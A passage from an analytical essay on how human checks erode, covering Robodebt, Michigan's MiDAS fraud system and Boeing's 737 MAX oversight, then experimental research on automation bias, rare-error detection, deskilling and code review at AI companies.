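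averaged income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

deduction = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

alleged debt = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

She owes nothing. The table compares her with two people who also claimed for 13 fortnights and reported no income, but who were lying.

| Worker | Annual income | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned A$2,000 a fortnight, only after leaving benefits | A$26,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
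| Earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year | A$26,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Earned A$1,000 a fortnight, only while on benefits | A$13,000 | A$5,850 | A$2,600 |

The software cannot distinguish the first two workers, though only one is honest. A payslip would show the difference. Averaging also misses more than half of what the third worker owes. It is accurate only when pay is steady, which it often isn't for people who move on and off benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the inquiry, adds that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

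According to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Officials deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts. The judge noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

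### Warnings before and after the launch

In late 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, because entitlement depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. A policy adviser also warned that the debts might be wrong. In February 2015, Human Services told ministers that the law would have to change. By 3 March, the proposal drafted for cabinet said that no new law was needed and did not mention averaging. Cabinet approved the measure as part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings to come from Robodebt.

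After the launch, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other people with the same problem could not cite them. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, had heard from many distressed constituents. He says in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (Wilkie, 2023) that in 2016 he warned the public, ministers and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

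The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix what it treated as minor early problems. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the Ombudsman's investigation. The outside review should have stopped the scheme, but it therefore helped to prolong it by more than two years.

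Lawsuits ended Australia's Robodebt scheme. Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken. The government asked for an opinion from its Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that aspects of income averaging were unlawful. In November the government announced that it would stop claiming debts based on averaging alone, and it conceded Amato's case. It later cancelled the debts and refunded the money.

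The government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, including some owed by people who really had been overpaid, rather than have officers recheck each one. That was fair, since the department had no lawful basis for its figures, and much quicker than reopening 433,000 files. As a result, nobody knows how much of the A$1.763 billion officers would have confirmed by checking payslips.

### What the Royal Commission changed

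In August 2022, a new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that the proposal was apt to mislead cabinet.

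The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations on its website, although the government counts 56 and says it has accepted all of them, some only in principle. The anti-corruption commission reported in March 2026 that changes to the budget process and to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman were in place. Proposals must now state whether they need a change in the law, a requirement that would have exposed the omission of this information in 2015. The recommendations on automation were weaker, because the Royal Commission said only that the government should "consider" a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government could therefore accept these recommendations without creating the framework or the body.

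Few individuals have faced consequences. The anti-corruption commission investigated six people and found in 2026 that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a Human Services manager, had misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet proposal. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because their key admissions to it could not be used in a criminal court.

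A 2021 settlement paid about A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share. Someone who had repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving a loss, or submit evidence for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and to make the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October. The scheme was meant to save money, but The New Daily puts its total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

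### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan automated a similar calculation two years before Australia, when its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette), one aim was to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. The previous system had required a person to review each accusation of fraud.

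Cost was not the only motive for automation. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a contractor recommended it to change an agency culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences were "too punitive on the claimant". By hesitating, the staff were doing what a human check is supposed to do.

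The court describes how a case could go from suspicion to seizure of money:

1. MiDAS compared an employer's quarterly wage report with the weeks in which the claimant had drawn benefits. If the employer had not itemised the wages by week, the software spread them evenly over 13 weeks.
2. It sent a questionnaire by post or put it in the claimant's online account, sometimes years after the benefits had ended. The notification emails did not mention fraud.
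3. If the claimant did not answer within 10 or 14 days, the software found deliberate fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose certain answers from a list, even if the claimant had denied giving false information intentionally.
4. It issued notices demanding repayment, with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment and interest of 1% a month.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the agency could seize tax refunds and wages.

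Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who had drawn benefits for six months. He appealed in time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It finally read what he had submitted, found that he had been entitled to the benefits, and declared its decision void that September, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

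The errors here were false accusations, which cost claimants money and for a time benefited the agency, whereas the pandemic programmes had let false claims through, mainly at the government's expense. The agency's penalty fund rose from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Under the restart-cost model, a manager who counted only the agency's own losses had no reason to restore the check.

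### What the 93% error rate measured

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a first batch of 22,427 cases, of which the agency reversed 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The agency began with cases that the computer had decided, so the batch was not a random sample. Reversal rates were lower in the complete review (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

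| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| All cases referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. The 85% therefore measures how often the agency could not support an accusation of fraud, which is a serious failure, but not how often the computer flagged someone who had been paid correctly.

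The 44% reversal rate is more troubling for anyone who expects a human reviewer to fix such a system. At an interim stage, the agency reported that 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement came from averaging wages over a quarter (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Investigators had worked from the same unreliable figures as the software. The gap between 85% and 44% also cannot be credited to the investigators, because the cases referred to them may have been different from the start.

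Even the number of cases a person examined is uncertain. The agency's final review counted 64% of cases as decided by computer, but the federal court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% had potentially been "auto-adjudicated" in the sense used in an earlier lawsuit. Staff could advance a case by clicking to record that no reply had arrived, and when they decided a case themselves, they could follow the same decision trees as the software. An employee's name in the file was therefore weak evidence that anyone had considered whether the claimant meant to deceive.

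### How Michigan restored the check

Lawyers noticed a surge in appeals, and the press began to report on it. In April 2015 claimants sued state officials in federal court, and in August the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions. Official audits came later. The US Department of Labor reported in November 2015 that the practice broke federal law, partly because no employee had assessed whether claimants intended to mislead. The state's auditor published its criticisms in April 2016. These reports made it harder for the agency to return to automatic decisions.

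A settlement in early 2017 required Michigan's unemployment agency to have a person review every potential fraud case (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The agency finished rechecking 62,784 old cases that August and began refunding $20.8 million. Of the three organisations, it came closest to both restoring a human check and fully reviewing past cases.

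Compensation for the harm took much longer. The state argued that claimants had sued too late and could not claim damages, but its Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could. In January 2024 a judge approved $20 million for about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). A federal appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that the forms they were responsible for violated the Constitution. The court did not decide whether the forms were in fact unconstitutional (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

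Requiring human review did not fix every other problem. In *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (Bridge Michigan, 2021), a lawyer said people still called him every day with problems similar to the earlier ones. His callers are not a representative sample, and the pandemic had overwhelmed the agency. But reviewers can still approve bad accusations, even when every accusation needs their approval. In 2023 the state signed a contract to replace MiDAS.

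### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so for decades it has authorised some of the manufacturers' employees to approve designs on its behalf. Until 2009 the FAA appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly. That year Boeing joined a system in which the company chose them and they reported to its own managers. By the late 2010s about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this system, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

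An engineer still examined each design and could reject it, but that engineer's career now depended on the company that wanted it approved. In 2011, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned of weak oversight. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a House committee later published, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX under this system. It initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 79 of 91, according to the inspector general. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. In 2013, Boeing staff proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an existing system, according to meeting notes, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to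 act for the FAA agreed.

A MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. In both crashes, which killed 346 people in total, a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS.

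In November 2019 the FAA took back the final check on each new MAX, in which an inspector examines the finished aircraft and issues its airworthiness certificate. It did the same for the 787 in 2022, after Boeing had found manufacturing defects. For design approval, a December 2020 law required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it, prohibited managers from interfering with those employees, and limited the delegation of critical features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Company employees still do most of the work. Congress strengthened the delegated check rather than returning the whole job to government engineers, which would have required a far larger agency.

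### Inspectors on the factory floor

Boeing was also cutting a check that was entirely its own. Traditionally, a quality inspector looked at a job after a mechanic finished it. In 2019 The Seattle Times reported that Boeing planned to eliminate about 900 inspectors' jobs in the Seattle area over two years. Mechanics would verify more of their own work, and tools such as wrenches that record how tightly they have turned a bolt would replace some inspections. Boeing argued that inspecting work that almost never goes wrong adds little, and that preventing defects is better than searching for them. The machinists' union, which represented the inspectors, objected immediately. It had an interest in protecting jobs, but its members also knew which inspections found defects.

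On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to repair rivets and closed it without putting the bolts back. They had not made the required record of the removal, so no inspector was asked to check the plug afterwards.

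There is little evidence that the inspection cuts caused the accident, though many people blamed them. The rules still required an inspection of the bolts, and Boeing said that month that it had 20% more inspectors for its airliners than in 2019. The safety board instead blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight of the procedure for removing parts, and found that the FAA had not dealt effectively with repeated lapses in that procedure. If a form is missing, an inspection may not happen even though the rules require it. The accident looks more like the gradual drift Rasmussen described than the result of any single cut.

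The FAA temporarily grounded 171 aircraft of the same type, limited MAX production to 38 a month and sent more of its own inspectors into the factories. Boeing failed 33 of the 89 product audits that followed. Mike Whitaker, who then ran the FAA, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on auditing paperwork.

The FAA began to relax these restrictions in 2025. On 12 September it proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million, alleging among other things that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the authorised staff to approve a MAX after that person had found it did not meet the standards. Later that month the FAA still let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. In October the agency raised the MAX production limit to 42 a month.

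The FAA said that Boeing's production quality had improved and that its inspectors could do more good watching the assembly line than examining finished aircraft. Moving inspectors to the line is reasonable, since a panel hid the door plug's bolts by the time the aircraft was finished. Because similar aircraft come off the same line each week, alternating weeks between the FAA and Boeing would also let outsiders see whether Boeing's employees were less strict, if the FAA published the number of defects each found.

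### How long the checks were missing

The table measures each interval from when the weaker procedure came into use.

| Check | Weakened | First known warning | Returned | What forced the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of fortnightly income, Australia | July 2015 | Late 2014, before the launch | November 2019, after 4 years 4 months | Lawsuits |
| Human decision on fraud, Michigan | October 2013 | By April 2015, within 18 months | August 2015, after 22 months | Lawsuit, with press and federal pressure |
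| FAA control over who approves designs | 2009 | 2011, after 2 years | December 2020, in part, after 11 years | 346 deaths |
| Second inspection in Boeing's factories | 2019 | 2019, from the union | From January 2024, in part, after about 5 years | An accident without deaths |

In every case someone had given a warning well before the check returned, so a lack of information doesn't explain the delay. The people who warned generally had no power to stop anything. Government lawyers could only advise, a union could only complain, and a tribunal could only cancel one person's debt. In Australia and Michigan the checks came back only after claimants sued, and at Boeing only after accidents.

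Audits did less than one might expect. In Australia, the Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after being misled. In Michigan, the audits came after the agency had backed down. At the FAA, the inspector general had warned of problems for years before the crashes. Press coverage alone did not stop Robodebt either, since the department resumed it after the criticism of 2016. But publicity helped claimants find lawyers and each other, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the lawsuits.

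### What an inquiry can establish

Inquiries are good at establishing who knew what, and when. Emails written in 2015 are better evidence than later testimony because their writers did not know that a commissioner would read them in 2023. The Robodebt commission relied heavily on emails and briefing papers because it often lacked direct evidence of what officials had told each other. Documents it made public also became the basis for a new legal claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. That claim led to the additional A$475 million in compensation.

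However, an inquiry's reliability depends on its access to evidence. The Ombudsman and the Royal Commission examined the same scheme and reached opposite conclusions about its legality, largely because officials had misled the Ombudsman and the commission could compel evidence.

Inquiries are much worse at showing how dangerous it is to remove a check, because governments set them up only after something has gone wrong. Suppose organisations remove 100 checks, and ten removals end in a scandal. Investigators find that managers had ignored a warning in eight of the ten, and conclude that ignoring warnings leads to disaster. But suppose managers had also ignored a warning in 45 of the 90 removals that ended without a scandal. Then only 8 of the 53 ignored warnings, or 15%, preceded a scandal, compared with 2 of the other 47 removals, or 4%. Ignoring a warning would still be a bad sign, but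 most ignored warnings would not have led to a scandal. No inquiry can supply the figure of 45, because nobody investigates removals that end without a scandal, such as New Jersey's decision to stop inspecting private cars.

The same selection bias distorts the intervals in the table, which includes only checks whose absence somebody noticed and made public. A check that has been missing for 20 years without a scandal does not appear, so the typical check probably takes longer to return than these cases suggest.

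An inquiry also cannot test what would have happened if the check had stayed in place. In Australia, an officer with payslips would almost certainly have rejected most of the false debts, because the payslips would have exposed the arithmetic error. It is much less clear that FAA engineers would have stopped MCAS if they had kept the authority to approve it, because Boeing had played down the system to them too. In Michigan, investigators did look at more than 22,000 cases, but the agency later reversed 44% of their fraud findings.

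## Experiments on whether human reviewers still catch errors

An experimenter can test whether a software fraud flag sways reviewers by giving different reviewers the same case and changing only what they learn about the software. Michigan's files cannot show whether the investigators whose fraud findings the agency later reversed would have reached the same conclusions without the flag.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, telling some that a person had set the score and others that an AI had. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the score was too harsh, the unfairness that remained after the teachers' corrections was 22% larger if they thought an AI had set it, PsyPost reported. When the score was too generous,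 the label made no difference. The teachers deferred more to the AI than to a person only when the error hurt the student. The false debts in Australia and Michigan also hurt the people being assessed.

### Following a wrong recommendation

With automation bias, a reviewer may follow a machine's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says people may miss the signs of an error or assume that the machine's judgment is better than their own. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Automation bias is therefore more likely in an office where approving takes one click and objecting requires filling out a form.

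Reviewers can be less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for faults in video games. On cases the AI misjudged, they were right 20.3% of the time with its help and 32.2% without it.

Participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results* accepted a system's advice on which way to manoeuvre more often when it was right (75% of the time) than when it was wrong (57%). Making the system's reasoning more transparent did not help them reject wrong advice. They followed wrong advice in 60.6% of cases with the added information and 51.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

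Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI was confident. They still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the AI could therefore make them reject more good advice.

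*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and adopting its error spoiled the diagnosis in 12 of those 120, or 10%. That is only 0.2% of all assisted readings, mostly because the AI was seldom wrong. The pathologists still did much better than most participants in other experiments.

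### Errors that give no warning

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. Each person did six tasks. In two the agent's program was correct, in two it failed an automatic test, and in two it contained an error that the test did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee a correct program.

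Participants fixed 28 of the 71 undetected errors, or 39%. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the error, they still rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time would have gone to repairing the errors they found, so the difference does not prove that more time would have helped on the other tasks.

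A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

| Task | How often the machine was wrong | What people did with its errors |
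|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 with no warning | Fixed 39% of errors that gave no warning |
| Lung samples | 2.3% of readings | Lost a correct diagnosis in 10% of them |
| Manoeuvres | 8 trials | Rejected the bad advice 43% of the time |
| Questions on which the AI had low confidence | 62% of questions | Adopted the wrong answer more often than not |

The last row comes from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which tested a common proposal in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Seeing the AI's leading answers helped people when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. The proposal gives people the cases where an independent opinion is most valuable, so it may work better if they form that opinion before seeing the AI's.

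### Why people miss rare errors

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in half the images, and 30% when it appeared in 1%. This matters for anyone who reviews a good machine's output, because improving the machine makes its remaining errors rarer.

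*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people can still tell them from other items about as well, but demand more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed this effect about as strongly as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals favoured striking results, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

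Demanding more evidence when errors are rare is partly reasonable. Suppose a smudged date appears on 60% of forged documents and 10% of genuine ones. If half of all documents are forged, a smudged one has an 86% chance of being forged. If only 2% are forged, that chance falls to 11%, and a clerk who stops every smudged document will be wrong about eight times in nine. She is right to hesitate unless a missed forgery does much more harm than a wrongful refusal. If it does, her employer has to tell her, because she will learn from her daily work that smudges are harmless.

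Adding more reviewers may not help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of those on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each of three independent reviewers has a chance *p* of being right, then

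chance that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

A majority of three independent reviewers is right 78% of the time if each reviewer is right 70% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Requiring a majority of signatures to stop a case therefore catches fewer errors than relying on a single reviewer if the typical reviewer misses most errors. Letting any one reviewer stop a case would catch more errors, but it would also stop more good cases.

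Evidence on time pressure is mixed. In a face-matching experiment, rushing people made them rely more on the machine, but Caruso and colleagues found no significant link between time limits and the effect of rarity. They suggest that experiments with strict deadlines may also use simpler images, which would hide any harm from the deadline.

### Whether doctors lose the skill

A reviewer who has relied on a machine for months might do worse once it is gone, which would make a human check harder to restart. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The AI in the study marks suspicious spots on the screen.

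The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is hard to explain by chance.

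But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else in the clinics may have changed over those six months. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. The review found no other study that directly measured this loss of skill.

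*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a near-replication in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

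| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4%, while AI was in use for other patients |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

Neither Norwegian group lost skill overall. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain in the last phase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The three who had found polyps least often at the start performed few colonoscopies in that phase, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate was a fall of 31%, with a range of 11% to 47%, so the two studies do not clearly contradict each other.

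Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse without the AI while they are still using it on other patients, and recover once it is gone. If so, reviewers who fully replaced the machine would regain their ability to catch errors, but those who only occasionally reviewed cases by hand in a mostly automated office would not. Alternatively, losing the AI may have made little difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors. It had not helped them find more polyps, perhaps because they paid it little attention.

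Two other studies also found no decline. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not worsen over the three years after the AI arrived, although the practice they gained in that time could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better on their own, but it studied only six doctors. The Polish result is a reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it is too little evidence to establish that automation generally destroys skill.

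### Green's objection to oversight rules

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these rules require, and that training and explanations do not reliably fix this. He also argues that the rules make a flawed system look safe. An agency can then adopt an algorithm that the public would otherwise reject, and when it goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision.

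If an agency would run an algorithm with or without human review, even a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors is better than none. But if people accept the algorithm only because they were promised a reviewer, the public is exposed to the other 70% of errors, which it would otherwise have avoided.

*Putting a human in the loop* supports Green on this point. In that experiment, giving people a chance to adjust an algorithm's predictions increased its uptake but made the decisions less accurate. People also did not step in more often when the algorithm's errors were largest. They adjusted 60% of those predictions, compared with 64% of predictions with smaller errors.

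Green proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the algorithm's use and have to approve it before it could begin. These requirements would have seriously hindered Robodebt. They would do less to prevent a check from weakening after launch, unless the agency had to produce new evidence every year or so.

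### Training, better tools and planted errors

Green's critics can reply that most experiments test untrained people with badly designed tools. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that participants who were warned were less likely to absorb an AI's bias, although they still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of undetected errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that rise.

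Changing what the machine shows reviewers may achieve more. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded. An assistant that cited its sources cut their errors by 62% on one requirement and by nearly half on two others, and reduced reviewing time by over 25%. These averages cover all the assistant's output, so they do not show how often people caught its mistakes. The game-testing experiment suggests that an accurate description can help reviewers even when the AI's verdict is wrong. When the AI described a scene correctly but gave the wrong verdict, people were right 51.7% of the time, compared with 37.0% without AI.

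*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites research in which clinicians reading medical scans relied too heavily on a computer's marks, especially when they saw the marks before making their own first decision. Showing the marks afterwards takes longer, because the clinician has to examine every scan unaided first.

Employers can also test reviewers by planting known errors in the work they check. Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners this way. Software adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must retrain.

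Planted errors may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised detection of the most often planted letter from 70.5% to 78.9%, but detection of the other letter hardly changed. Planted errors therefore need to resemble real ones, which is difficult when fraudsters keep inventing new methods.

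Feedback can help or harm. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result of every case strengthened the effect of rarity, because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Feedback on planted targets reminds people that targets do turn up. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept cancerous cells at 20% of the ordinary images but raised them to 50% of the images that came with feedback. People then missed fewer cancerous cells but gave more false alarms.

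Improving detection takes many more planted errors than measuring it. Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases a year, 200 of them with errors. Planting 100 more would measure the office's catch rate to within about ten percentage points. But in the first of Becker's experiments, the planted targets raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach that share, the office would have to plant about 3,070 errors, adding nearly a third to its workload. A smaller number might still help, but the letter experiments do not show how much.

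*Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites research showing that tests with planted errors can overstate how many natural errors reviewers catch, so an office would still need to recheck some approved cases.

### Jobs, quotas and months of practice

Laboratory results may understate how well reviewers catch errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs.

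But real jobs bring pressures that a laboratory does not. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) notes that Green told the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases and tight schedules. At the speeds in the programming experiment, a reviewer taking 10.8 minutes per case would finish about 44 in an eight-hour day, while one taking 5.8 minutes would finish about 83. A manager who counts only finished cases would prefer the faster reviewer, even though that reviewer misses the errors.

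Participants in an experiment can also reject the machine's advice without risking their jobs. The Army inspectors at Lockland and the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator had formal authority to refuse, but some had reason to fear using it. An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show whether a reviewer whose employer plans to automate her job would object more often to prove her worth, or less often to avoid seeming slow.

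Most experiments are also too short to show how months of correct output affect reviewers' attention. The colonoscopy studies lasted long enough, but they measured how doctors performed without the machine, not whether they still noticed its mistakes. An employer could test whether reviewers still notice mistakes by planting errors from the first day and comparing each reviewer's catch rate over a year, preferably in several offices with randomly assigned quotas.

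## Competition and human review at AI companies

Competition, like quotas, gives reviewers a reason to hurry. The leading AI developers often release similar models within months of each other, so each week that one of them takes for checks gives the others time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls the resulting race to the bottom "very real". He also thinks competition can raise standards. He writes that when job candidates say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, its rivals become much more interested in that practice.

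People examine an AI company's work at several points:

- *Code review.* An engineer other than the author reads a change to the company's software and can refuse to accept it.
- *Testing before release.* Staff and hired experts look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in a new model.
- *Sign-off under a safety framework.* Executives decide whether the safeguards are strong enough for what the model can do, following the company's own written policy on severe risks.
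- *Outside evaluation.* People who do not work for the company test the model or examine its procedures.

Outside evaluators usually cannot stop a release. Their work counts as a human check, as defined earlier, only if someone who can stop the release has to consider their findings.

### Code review under a target to double output

The most detailed record of how a push for speed affects code review comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI wrote about 90% of the changes.

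| Code changes at the company | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes, with early 2025 as 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

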